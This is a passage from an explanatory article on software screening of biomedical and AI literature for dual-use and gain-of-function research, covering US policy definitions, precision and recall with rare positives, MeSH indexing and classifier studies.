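# Screening scientific literature for dual-use and dangerous-capability research: precision, recall and rare positives

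## What a literature screen looks for and how its errors are counted

A literature screen searches a large body of scientific papers for the few whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The published screens deal with biology, where the worry is research that makes a disease deadlier or easier to spread. In artificial intelligence, a screen would look for dangerous-capability research, meaning AI research that would materially advance a dangerous capability, though there is no generally agreed definition of this class yet. Usually, software scores every paper and subject experts review those with high scores. The users are journals and preprint servers deciding what to publish, funders checking what they pay for, policy analysts counting how much risky work exists, and builders of AI training sets deciding which papers to leave out.

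A screen errs when it flags a harmless paper or misses a dangerous one. Counting either error requires a definition of "dangerous", and in biology that definition has changed several times since 2012.

### Dual-use research, gain of function and pandemic pathogens

Almost any finding in the life sciences has some conceivable harmful use, so the label "dual use" alone excludes very little. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel the US government set up in 2005, introduced a narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC). According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the category covers research that one can reasonably anticipate will yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or materiel. The word "directly"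 excludes results that would need years of further invention before anyone could abuse them, and "reasonably anticipate" excludes harm that only hindsight reveals.

Applying this to a particular experiment is harder. A year before the board existed, editors of major life-science journals had declared that some information was too risky to publish, though "we cannot capture it with lists or definitions". The US policy of 2012 tried lists anyway. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven experimental effects, which Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, set out in full. In general terms, an experiment on a listed agent called for oversight if researchers could reasonably expect it to do any of the following:

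- make the agent more harmful;
- weaken immunity or vaccination against it;
- make it resistant to drugs or other protective measures, or help it escape detection;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- change which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- make a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent.

In public debate, the more common term is gain-of-function research, which means experiments that give an organism a new or stronger function. Only a small part of this research makes pathogens more dangerous. Godbold and colleagues at Signature Science, RAND and Battelle searched titles and abstracts in PubMed, the main public database of biomedical literature, for the phrase "gain of function" and found 20,099 papers. About 14,750 of them, over 73%, concerned mutations in mostly human genes, in fields such as cancer and neurobiology,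 and mentioned no microbe.

The US category of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is narrower than either term. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people and likely to cause moderate to severe disease or death. A PEPP results when someone increases such a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or ability to evade immunity, recreates an extinct one, or gives pandemic potential to a pathogen that lacked it.

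### The American rules from 2012 to late 2026

A 2014 policy extended the 2012 scheme to research institutions, and a 2017 framework added a separate review for work that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the government combined the two in a single policy, which widened the DURC category from 15 agents to more than 100 and from seven effects to nine, and introduced PEPP as a second category. According to Godbold and colleagues, the wider DURC category was still awaiting implementation when the government rescinded it.

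On 5 May 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The order reused the seven effects from 2012 but replaced the short list of agents with a second condition, that the work could have significant consequences for society. Researchers and the policy office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of biomedical research, reportedly struggled to apply these criteria consistently.

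The current rules, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), date from 20 July 2026 and replace the 2024 policy along with the oversight arrangements of 2012, 2014 and 2017. They bar federal funding for research that could have significant negative societal consequences and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, which are close to the original seven effects. Research that might meet this definition can receive funding only after an independent review body concludes that it does not. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, is exempt from the prohibition unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The policy places no new duty on journals but suggests that they consider special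 review procedures for manuscripts in this area.

Sources disagree about how clear the new definition is. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, describes the policy on its page of the same title as a single, clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording could complicate the rules. Agency guidance might settle some of this, but agencies have been slow to issue it. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects already identified as potentially dangerous would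 stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still had the policy on its watchlist and showed no such requirements.

For anyone building a screen, the move away from lists matters more than the dates. Software can easily check whether a paper names one of 15 agents, but deciding whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences" requires judging its possible effects in the world, and the abstract may not contain the information needed to do that. In addition, a screen trained on papers that reviewers labelled under the 2012 rules detects a somewhat different class from the one the 2026 rules describe, and its errors are measured against the older definition.

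### Why anyone uses software for this

The main reason to screen with software is the volume of papers. PubMed adds well over a million records a year. arXiv, a preprint server where much AI research appears, receives more than 200,000 papers a year, and bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, receives tens of thousands. A specialist who spent five minutes on each of a million abstracts would need about 83,000 hours, or about 46 working years.

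Few people can do that reading well. The National Academies described the circle of experts in biosecurity policy as small, and found that most biologists knew little about its discussions. The 2026 policy requires each institution doing potentially dangerous work to have a panel of at least five qualified scientists, with one national body above all the panels, but these bodies review research proposals and projects, not the literature. Most published papers, preprints and privately funded work from other countries never reach them.

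Between 2005 and 2012 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed only six manuscripts. The National Academies noted that some people took the small number as a sign that there was no great problem, and others as a sign that problematic research was going unnoticed. Nobody could tell which view was right, because journals do not pool data on the papers they reject or alter over dual-use concerns. Screening the whole literature with software is one way to find out, provided someone has measured what the software misses.

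### From a paper to a flag

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, here "of concern" and "harmless". It uses features, which are pieces of information about a paper, such as a word in the abstract, the name of an organism or an index term. Index terms often come from MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), the controlled vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to describe articles in MEDLINE, the core of PubMed. Two articles on the same subject should have the same heading even if their wording differs.

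In a simple classifier each feature has a weight, which training on labelled examples has fixed in advance. The program adds up the weights of the features that a paper has, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here b is the constant, each w is a weight, and each x is 1 if the paper has that feature and 0 if it does not. Suppose the constant is −4, feature A has a weight of 2.5, feature B has 2, and feature C, which is typical of harmless papers, has −1.5. A paper with none of the features scores 0.02. One with A alone scores 0.18, one with A and B scores 0.62, and one with all three scores 0.27. Other classifiers, such as a large language model that rates papers against written criteria, reach their scores differently, but the steps after scoring are the same.

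The threshold is the score above which the screen flags a paper for review. At 0.5, it flags only the paper with A and B. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 also flags the papers scoring 0.18 and 0.27, with no change to the classifier. A person picks the threshold, and the right choice depends on what the user can accept missing and how many papers the reviewers can read. A score of 0.62 does not reliably mean a 62% chance that the paper is dangerous, because developers often train on sets in which dangerous papers are far more common than in the literature, which makes the raw scores too high.

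### Counting the errors

Suppose a screen covers 1,000 papers, of which 20 are positives, meaning papers that truly belong to the class the screen is meant to find. The share of positives, here 2%, is the base rate. At a moderate threshold the screen flags 50 papers, and careful readers then determine which of the 1,000 are positives. The numbers in these tables are invented for illustration.

| | Positives | Harmless papers | Total |
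|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 35 (false positives) | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 945 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three rates come out of this table, and they differ in what they divide by.

- Precision is the share of flagged papers that are positives: 15 / 50, or 30%. A reviewer working through the flags would find that seven in ten were false alarms.
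- Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of positives that the screen flags: 15 / 20, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless papers that the screen flags: 35 / 980, or about 3.6%.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example, the 35 wrongly flagged papers are 3.6% of all harmless papers, which is the false-positive rate, but 70% of all flagged papers. The gap arises because harmless papers outnumber positives 49 to 1, and it widens as positives become rarer.

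Moving the threshold changes all three rates at once:

| Threshold | Flagged | Positives found | False positives | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| High | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 40% | 0.2% | 98.6% |
| Middle | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% | 75% | 3.6% | 96.0% |
| Low | 200 | 19 | 181 | 9.5% | 95% | 18.5% | 81.8% |
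| Flag everything | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |

Lowering the threshold can only add papers to the flagged set, so recall and the false-positive rate either rise or stay the same. Precision falls whenever the newly added papers contain a smaller share of positives than the set already had. This usually happens with any classifier that works at all, because it ranks the clearest cases highest. Each further positive also brings many more false alarms. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds seven more positives and adds 33 false alarms, or about five per positive. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds four more positives and adds 146 false alarms, or more than 36 per positive. To be sure of finding the last positive, reviewers would have to read the remaining 800 papers.

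The last column gives accuracy, the share of all papers that the screen classifies correctly, which is close to useless here. A screen that flags nothing classifies all 980 harmless papers correctly and scores 98%, though it finds no positives. The middle threshold finds three-quarters of the positives but scores only 96%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would take the high threshold, which misses 12 of the 20 dangerous papers and scores only 0.6 percentage points more than flagging nothing. Accuracy counts a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad, so when nearly every paper is harmless, the number of false alarms largely determines which threshold scores best.

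Counts by Godbold and colleagues show the precision of a real but very crude screen, a PubMed search for the phrase "gain of function". Of the 20,099 papers that contain the phrase, 145 appeared on inspection to concern dangerous gain-of-function research under the seven criteria, a precision of 0.7%. Of those 145, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. If only the 86 experimental papers count as positives, precision drops to 0.4%.

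The phrase also seems to have poor recall. During other projects, the same team had gathered 62 papers in which a microbe gained a disease-related function from another species' genetic material. Only 12 of them, about 19%, used the phrase in the title or abstract. This figure is only a rough indication of the phrase's recall, because some of the 62 papers would not meet any of the seven criteria and the collection is not a random sample of dangerous work.

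## Index terms, expert keywords and ordinary words as features

A classifier can use more than a single phrase to assess a paper, such as its MeSH terms, a list of words that experts associate with dangerous work, or every word in its title and abstract. The choice of features determines which papers the screen can cover and how much it can detect about an experiment, so it limits precision and recall at any threshold.

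### How papers in MEDLINE get their MeSH terms

The National Library of Medicine had people index every MEDLINE article until 2011, then brought in software in stages. Since April 2022, software has assigned the index terms for all MEDLINE journals. The main gain was speed. Articles that people indexed in fiscal year 2021 took 145 days on average, whereas the software usually finishes within a day. Staff of the National Library of Medicine (2024) told librarians that automation had also cleared a backlog that peaked at over 850,000 articles.

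MTIA, the first system to index every journal, looked up words from the title and abstract in a dictionary of MeSH terms and synonyms, then applied hundreds of hand-written rules. One rule stopped it from adding the term Humans when a veterinary journal mentioned patients. In 2024 the Library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network that learns its own rules from examples. It learned from millions of MEDLINE records published between 2007 and 2022, according to *MTIX* (2024) in the NLM Technical Bulletin. For each new article, MTIX uses the title, abstract, journal name and dates, but not the full text, to calculate which terms are statistically likely to fit.

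Human curators then check about a third of the articles, usually within two weeks. They concentrate on genes and proteins, clinical trials and other subjects that people often search for. The Library does not list biosecurity among its reasons for checking an article.

The Library measured the software's accuracy against the terms that human indexers had chosen for about 32,000 articles, treating the human choices as correct. Precision and recall here refer to index terms, not dangerous papers. MTIX had 76% precision and 72% recall, while MTIA had 74% precision but only 49% recall.

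Some of the mismatches reflect reasonable differences in judgment, since two human indexers often choose different terms for the same article. When indexers reviewed MTIX's output on 185 articles, they judged only 12% of its extra terms plainly wrong. Counting the terms they judged equivalent or better as correct raised precision on those articles from 72% to 88%, but raised recall by only two points, to 69%. The current system's main weakness is therefore that it misses terms, which is the more harmful error for anyone trying to find every dangerous paper.

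MeSH terms also cover only part of the literature. The Library indexes MEDLINE journals, which make up most of PubMed, but not the preprints and other records in PubMed. Papers on bioRxiv and arXiv have no MeSH terms unless a MEDLINE journal later publishes them, so a screen that depends on MeSH would miss new biology at the preprint stage and could not cover AI research on arXiv.

New subjects are also hard to index, because MTIX needs many examples of a term before it can assign it, and people no longer index enough articles by hand to supply them. For new terms the Library has gone back to matching words, much as MTIA did. A screen may therefore get its least reliable index terms on new techniques, where it most needs good ones.

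### Why MeSH describes subjects better than experiments

Indexers describe an article with a set of MeSH headings, some with subheadings. The examples in the National Library of Medicine's *Use of MeSH in Indexing* include a single heading for head injuries, the heading Muscles with the subheading Injuries, and a pair of headings that together mean inflammation of one part of the gut. This system works well for identifying an article's subject but poorly for recording what the researchers did to an organism and what resulted.

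One study might weaken a bacterium to make a vaccine, another might measure how harmful samples of it from hospital patients are, and a third might make it more harmful. All three could correctly receive headings for the bacterium and for virulence, the capacity to cause disease. Only the third is relevant to a dual-use screen, but the headings do not record whether virulence rose, fell or stayed the same, or whether the researchers caused the change. Perfect indexing would not solve this problem, because the vocabulary has no standard way to express these differences.

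*Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, an older study of manual indexing, gives some support to this. It compared the terms assigned to 760 articles that the Library had indexed twice. Consistently indexed articles had more terms than expected from the MeSH categories for anatomy, organisms and chemicals, while inconsistently indexed articles had more from categories such as techniques and health care. Indexers thus seem to have agreed more readily on which organism an article concerned than on which methods mattered. The evidence is indirect, though, because the headings for biological processes, including virulence, are in a category that stood out in neither group. Analysts at Georgetown University who built a screen for gain-of-function papers found that MeSH terms could not select them.

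### What index terms do to precision and recall

Searching by an organism's index heading should be more precise than searching for its name. Many papers mention a pathogen only in passing, for instance as background or a comparison, and an indexer should leave it out of their headings. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, give the usual classroom example of a trial that excludes patients with diabetes. A word search for "diabetes" retrieves the trial, but a search by MeSH heading should not.

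Searching by heading could raise or lower recall. A heading groups papers that use different names for the same organism, but the search misses any relevant paper that lacks the heading. In an invented example, a set of 100,000 papers contains 20 positives. Searching for the names of certain pathogens retrieves 2,000 papers, including 18 of the positives, while searching for the corresponding headings retrieves 1,000 papers, including 16. The headings raise precision from 0.9% to 1.6% and lower recall from 90% to 80%. The heading search still retrieves 984 harmless papers, because most research on dangerous organisms is harmless.

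Requiring a second heading, such as one for virulence, would remove many of those papers but also increase the omissions. If MTIX assigns each appropriate heading 72% of the time and its misses are independent, it assigns both headings to only 52% of the papers that should have them. The same calculation for MTIA gives 24%. The true figures depend on the headings, because the software assigns some far more reliably than others and may miss two on the same paper for the same reason.

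Amar-Zifkin and colleagues measured how often MTIA's indexing omits a subject entirely. They drew 998 records that MTIA had indexed in early 2023 without human correction, and gave each one to two librarians. The librarians noted the main concepts from the title and abstract before seeing the assigned headings, then checked whether the headings covered them. Of the 711 records they could assess, 377 (53%) had adequate indexing, and 307 (43%) had no heading for at least one significant concept. A search that relies on the heading for a missing concept will not find those records.

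This result has limits because MTIA is no longer in use and the librarians excluded articles outside clinical health, including genetics work they found hard to judge. Laboratory research on pathogens could be indexed better or worse than the clinical articles they assessed. MTIX omits fewer terms, but an independent check is still pending. Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026), in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, announced a repeat of the study on MTIX records but had no main results to present in June 2026.

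Automated indexing also assigns wrong headings. MTIA once added Copper to an article about chronic urticaria, a skin condition, probably because the article shortened the condition's name to "CU". MTIX handles context better but not perfectly. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 publications on the software and cites a test in which MTIX assigned the heading for apple trees to 135 of 1,705 records that used "apple" figuratively or as part of a name. The reviewers concluded that automated indexing had improved greatly but was not yet equal to human indexing.

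Index terms for organisms and broad subjects therefore probably favour precision over recall. They improve neither when the task is to identify experiments that produced something dangerous, except by narrowing the set of papers to check. They suit a first-stage filter, a quick rule that decides which papers reach the main classifier or reviewer, provided the filter also accepts papers that name a relevant organism in the title or abstract.

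The move to software has also changed what index terms can add to those words. Human indexers could consult the full article, so a heading assigned in 2015 might record something mentioned only in the methods section. Unless a curator intervenes, a heading assigned today is a prediction from the title, abstract, journal and dates. It can still be useful, since MTIX has learned from millions of examples, far more than a small classifier has, but it draws on no further information about the experiment. A classifier trained on older headings and applied to recent ones may also make different errors from those its developers measured. Librarians' search filters have the same problem, and Giustini and colleagues report that some librarians now recommend retesting them.

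### Turning words into numbers

The main alternative to index terms is to use the words of the title and abstract directly. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually converts them to lower case. It may discard very common words such as "the" and "of". It then counts how often each remaining token occurs and represents the text as a row of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with zeros for tokens that do not appear.

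Raw counts give too much influence to words that appear everywhere. The standard correction is TF-IDF, short for term frequency-inverse document frequency. In a common version of the formula:

TF-IDF = (times the word occurs in this abstract / words in this abstract) × ln(abstracts in the collection / abstracts containing the word)

The first factor is larger when an abstract uses the word often, and the second is larger when few other abstracts use it. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 abstracts, and one of them is 100 words long and contains these three words:

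| Word | Times in the abstract | Term frequency | Abstracts containing it | Inverse document frequency | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 0.08 | 1,000 | ln(1) = 0 | 0 |
| cells | 4 | 0.04 | 500 | ln(2) = 0.69 | 0.028 |
| attenuated | 2 | 0.02 | 10 | ln(100) = 4.61 | 0.092 |

The word "attenuated", which means weakened, occurs half as often as "cells", but its TF-IDF value is more than three times as high. These values can replace the ones and zeros in a simple classifier's scoring formula. TF-IDF shows which words distinguish an abstract from the others, but not whether those words indicate danger. Training then gives each word a positive or negative weight. "Attenuated" could well get a negative weight, because it often appears in vaccine research.

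TF-IDF ignores word order. "The mutant strain spread less than the original strain" and "the original strain spread less than the mutant strain" contain the same words and so produce the same numbers, but only the second describes a pathogen that became better at spreading. Counting pairs of neighbouring words, a common improvement, doesn't help here because the two sentences also contain the same pairs. Like MeSH, TF-IDF can therefore miss the direction of an effect, but an abstract has many more words than a paper has MeSH headings, and some of those other words may indicate the direction.

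### The Sandia and Illinois experiment

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Illinois tested how well ordinary words could identify dual-use papers (Caswell, Ting and colleagues, 2019, *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*). The university supplied 272 PubMed abstracts that experts had labelled as not DURC, potential DURC or DURC, and the researchers merged the last two labels into a single positive class. The university also supplied about 130 keywords that experts used to recognise such papers.

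The team converted titles and abstracts to TF-IDF values and compared four classifiers:

- A linear support vector classifier (linear SVC) looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes.
- K-nearest neighbours gives an abstract the majority label of the 15 most similar abstracts.
- Naive Bayes estimates how probable the words are in each class, as if each word occurred independently of the others.
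- A random forest takes a majority vote among many small decision trees, here 100 of them, each asking at most two questions in a row.

The researchers gave positives three times the weight of harmless abstracts when training the linear SVC and the random forest, because they preferred extra false alarms to missed papers. They tested every classifier by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the abstracts into five parts with the same mix of classes, trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set.

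To find out which words mattered, they ran each classifier on the whole abstract, on the abstract with the expert keywords removed, and on the keywords alone. They also tried compressing the thousands of word values into two numbers per abstract. One such technique, spectral embedding, places abstracts on a flat map so that those with similar wording stay close together. The main results were as follows:

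| Classifier | Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVC | Whole abstract | 83% | 13% |
| Linear SVC | Keywords removed | 82% | 12% |
| Linear SVC | Keywords only | 78% | 39% |
| Random forest after spectral embedding | Whole abstract | 94% | 28% |
| Random forest after spectral embedding | Keywords only | 86% | 39% |

Removing the expert keywords made almost no difference to the linear SVC. With only the keywords, it found fewer positives and its false-positive rate tripled. K-nearest neighbours did even worse with keywords alone, as its recall fell from 80% to about 15%. Good performance on these abstracts therefore depended on words the experts had not listed.

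The reason may be that the keyword list contains words such as "novel", "efficient", "improve", "specific" and "stable" alongside terms for toxicity and virulence. "Improve" is common in all of biology, but an expert who knows from the rest of the abstract that a paper concerns a pathogen can see what the word implies. Experts may also recognise dangerous papers quite reliably without being able to list the words that led to their judgement.

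On the uncompressed abstracts, the random forest found about 96% of positives but wrongly flagged roughly half of the harmless ones. Compression lowered its false-positive rate to 28% and slightly reduced recall. A second set of slides under the same title, by Ting, Caswell and colleagues (2019), gives slightly different figures for the compressed version, with 93% recall and a false-positive rate of 25%. Naive Bayes found only 36% of positives and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless abstracts, partly because it was biased towards the more common harmless class.

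A poster on the same work, by Caswell, Ting and colleagues, describes the main result as detecting dual-use papers "with 90% accuracy", but that figure is approximately the best models' recall, not their accuracy. The slides do not include the number of positives among the 272 abstracts, so readers cannot calculate precision from these rates. In a full literature, models with a false-positive rate near 28% would flag more than a quarter of harmless papers.

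The results may also overstate performance somewhat. Four classifiers, three inputs and five ways of representing the text (including the uncompressed version) give 60 combinations, and the best of 60 results on 272 abstracts will be partly due to luck. The researchers did not test the chosen combination on a separate collection. Spectral embedding also has a practical drawback. The standard method computes the embedding from all the abstracts at once and needs an extra step to add a new paper.

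The harmless abstracts may also have come from different fields than the positives. If so, a classifier could do well by recognising the field, and the missing keywords would hardly matter. The slides do not include enough information to tell. Ting and colleagues wrote that more work was needed to explain what made classification easy, and that showing the method generalises would take larger and more varied collections. This first experiment gives good reason to use the whole abstract instead of a keyword list, but little evidence of how well a screen would perform outside the 272 abstracts.

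### Contextual embeddings

Most newer classifiers replace word counts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word or document. Items used in similar ways have similar numbers. Earlier embeddings give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. Contextual embeddings depend on the surrounding words, so "strain" gets different numbers in an article about bacteria than in one about injured muscles, and the two sentences about the mutant strain no longer have identical representations.

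Many of these classifiers are based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens, represents each token and its position as a set of numbers, and passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's numbers using those of the other tokens, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as relevant. A final step converts the result into a score, much as the simple classifier does with its weighted sum.

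Developers first train such a model to predict missing words in a large amount of unlabelled text, often biomedical abstracts. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled papers. The first stage is especially useful when positives are rare, because it gives the model some information about how words relate to each other, including words that are absent from the labelled papers. A TF-IDF classifier has no information about those absent words.

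The switch from MTIA to MTIX is the largest comparison of the two approaches described here, though its task was to assign index terms. MTIX combines an older type of neural network with two fine-tuned BERT-family models (National Library of Medicine, *Supplemental Q&A from February 28, 2024 NLM Office Hours*, 2024). Its recall was 72%, compared with 49% for dictionary matching and rules, with no loss of precision. Part of that gain may come from training on millions of examples rather than from using context, and no dual-use screen has nearly that many labelled papers.

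In *Fine-Tuning and Benchmarking Transformer Models for Multiclass Classification of Clinical Research Papers*, Zhou, Lokker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven biomedical transformer models on titles and abstracts from a collection of 162,380 papers, which experts had sorted into original studies, reviews, guidelines and non-experimental articles. The best models reached an average F1 of at least 0.89. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. Performance fell on a separate collection of about 48,000 older papers.

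The models were less accurate on guidelines and non-experimental articles. The researchers suggest that the small number of examples and their varied content may explain this. Guidelines made up only 1.8% of the collection, but that was 2,929 papers, more than ten times the size of the entire Sandia collection. Giving rare classes more weight in training improved recall but lowered most other measures, much as lowering a threshold would. Contextual models therefore still have difficulty with rare classes, even when the class is fairly easy to define.

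### Using index terms to create training data

Index terms can also serve as labels, so that people don't have to read thousands of papers to train a classifier. *Classifying literature mentions of biological pathogens as experimentally studied* tested this on the narrower task of identifying which pathogens mentioned in a paper the researchers had actually worked with. Dual-use screening requires a similar step before assessing what the experiment did.

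The researchers built the READBiomed-Pathogens collection from MeSH terms, a taxonomy of organisms and a public database of genetic sequences that links to articles. They assumed that if a pathogen appeared among an article's index terms, the article reported an experiment on it. They acknowledged that this is often wrong, because a review or a survey of cases can have the same term, but it gave them 133,076 training examples without manual labelling. Human indexers had assigned most of the terms, because the collection predates the National Library of Medicine's automated indexing.

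Their method had two steps. First, a dictionary of about 84,000 names, together with search patterns for toxins, found every pathogen mentioned in a title or abstract. A classifier then tried to remove those mentioned only in passing. During training the researchers replaced each pathogen's name with a neutral marker, which made the classifier rely on the surrounding words and not on which pathogen it was. Finally, they tested the method on 87 articles that experts had labelled by hand, most of them about influenza:

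| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name dictionary alone | 56% | 83% |
| Dictionary, then a linear classifier using word counts | 56% | 81% |
| Dictionary, then a BERT classifier | 61% | 80% |

The dictionary found most of the relevant pathogens, but nearly half of its results were wrong. Adding a BERT filter raised precision by about five percentage points and lowered recall by about three, while a filter based on word counts did not help. This is consistent with the argument for contextual embeddings, since the task depends on how an abstract refers to a pathogen.

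The comparison rests on very small numbers, though, and a few different articles could have changed it. The published rates exactly match a test set with 59 relevant pathogens, where the dictionary reported 87 results and 49 were correct. If those were the counts, the BERT filter removed eight incorrect results and two correct ones, while the filter using word counts removed only one result, a correct one. The test also covered only whether researchers experimented on a pathogen, and most such experiments pose no unusual danger.

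### Combining features

The clearest way to compare features would be to train the same classifier on index terms, on words and on both, using the same labelled papers each time. The Sandia experiment compared keywords and other words this way but did not include MeSH. READBiomed-Pathogens used MeSH to create the labels, so its results cannot show how useful MeSH would be as a feature.

In *Fifty Ways to Tag your Pubtypes*, Cohen, Schneider and colleagues (2021) come closer to testing combinations of features. They built classifiers for 50 types of publication and study design, such as reviews and randomised trials, again using existing index terms as labels. The classifiers used six groups of features: word pairs from titles, word pairs from abstracts, the most frequent words of each type, words that tend to occur with those in the paper, document embeddings, and the journal. In preliminary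 tests on five study designs, the researchers added and removed groups and found that they needed all six for the best results.

The finished classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.90 or more for 44 of the 50 types. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even words, word pairs and embeddings from the same abstract evidently overlapped less than one might expect, and the journal provided some information that the abstract did not.

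This may not hold for dual-use research, because authors tend to name their study design but few describe their work as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues also had almost eight million training articles, enough to learn weights for a very large number of features. With only a few hundred labelled papers, adding features can make it easier for a classifier to memorise chance patterns in the training set. Index terms are still worth testing alongside words, particularly for organisms with many names, as long as the screen also works on papers without them.

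### What full text can add

All the experiments so far used titles and abstracts, which often leave out details that a dual-use screen needs. An abstract may name the disease but not the strain, or report the main finding but not the modifications that led to it. For example, some of the pathogens that READBiomed-Pathogens missed did not appear in the title or abstract. About 19% of the records in the collection had only a title and no abstract.

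Several studies that Giustini and colleagues reviewed found that indexing improved when the software had all or part of the full text. Methods sections are especially useful because they record which species the researchers used and what they did. A contextual model that reads the methods section might detect a relevant experiment even if the abstract describes only its medical purpose. However, these studies tested how well software assigns index terms, so the size of the benefit when screening for dangerous research is unknown.

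Full text can also lower precision because it contains far more passing references than an abstract does, in the introduction, the discussion and the comparisons with earlier work. The READBiomed researchers noticed this with PubMed Central, a public archive of full articles, where a link between an article and a pathogen often meant only that the pathogen's name occurred somewhere in the text. A classifier needs to account for the section a word comes from, or it will mistake a remark about someone else's experiment for a description of the work being reported.

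Access and length also limit the use of full text. Under its agreements with publishers, the Library cannot process the full text of many journals by computer, and only about 10% of the articles in READBiomed-Pathogens had openly licensed full text. Many BERT models accept at most 512 tokens, which is enough for most abstracts but only a small part of an article. Newer language models accept much longer texts, but processing a million articles still costs far more than processing a million abstracts.

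A developer could reduce the cost of full-text screening by screening abstracts first and fetching the full text only for those with a moderately high score. The second stage could then remove false alarms and raise precision. It could not recover a dangerous paper that the abstract stage had rejected, so recall for the whole screen could not exceed recall at the abstract stage, and the threshold for abstracts would have to be low.

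## How the published screens were built: weak labels, dictionaries and language models

Three published screens of the biology literature begin with a filter, which limits the recall of every later step. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) wrote *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. They used index terms, then a neural network trained on the output of rough rules. Godbold and colleagues used word lists to sort papers containing "gain of function", then read the remaining papers. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, matched preprints against a list of names and had a large language model (LLM) score the matches.

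| Literature screened | Papers at the start | Left after the first-stage filter | Main stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, 2000 to mid-2022 | About 37 million records of all years | 159,227 | Neural network | "About 7,000" papers, a figure with more than one possible meaning |
| PubMed abstracts containing "gain of function" | 20,099 | 5,346 | Human readers | 145 presumed dangerous |
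| bioRxiv preprints, 2024–2025 | 52,713 | 2,361, of which 1,000 went further | GPT-4.1 | 232 flagged |

The three results are not comparable, because each team was looking for something different.

### The Georgetown filter

The Georgetown team wanted to map research that makes pathogens better or worse at causing disease. Its positives therefore include loss-of-function research, which weakens pathogens, often to make vaccines. The team combined gain- and loss-of-function research because both use the same methods and researchers cannot always predict whether an experiment will strengthen or weaken a pathogen. A paper qualified if the work had raised or lowered a pathogen's growth, the harm it did to infected cells or animals, its transmission, its ability to evade immunity, or its resistance to drugs and other countermeasures.

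To reduce PubMed to a manageable size, the team kept an article only if it met all of these conditions:

- it appeared in 2000 or later;
- its publication type suggested original research, not a review or news item;
- it had the MeSH heading Animals or one of 221 headings for particular animals;
- it had at least one heading from a list of 556 viruses, 777 infections and 115 other pathogen terms;
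- it had both a title and an abstract.

This left 159,227 candidates. The filter excludes any relevant article that has no MeSH headings or lacks either of the two required kinds. The animal condition still admits some papers that did not use animal models, which made up about 29% of those the team finally identified, but experiments done entirely in human cells might lack the heading. The team did not estimate how many relevant papers the filter removed.

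### Labels from rules that disagree

A neural network needs far more labelled examples than a few experts can produce by reading. After reviewing more than 300 papers to settle their criteria, the analysts therefore wrote 201 labelling rules on a commercial platform called Snorkel Flow. Each rule checks the text for a simple feature, which counts for or against the paper's relevance. The word "recombinant", which refers to genetic material combined from different sources, counted for relevance, while "human trial" counted against it. If a rule finds nothing it can use, it gives no label. Training on labels made this way, rather than by people who have read each paper, is called weak supervision.

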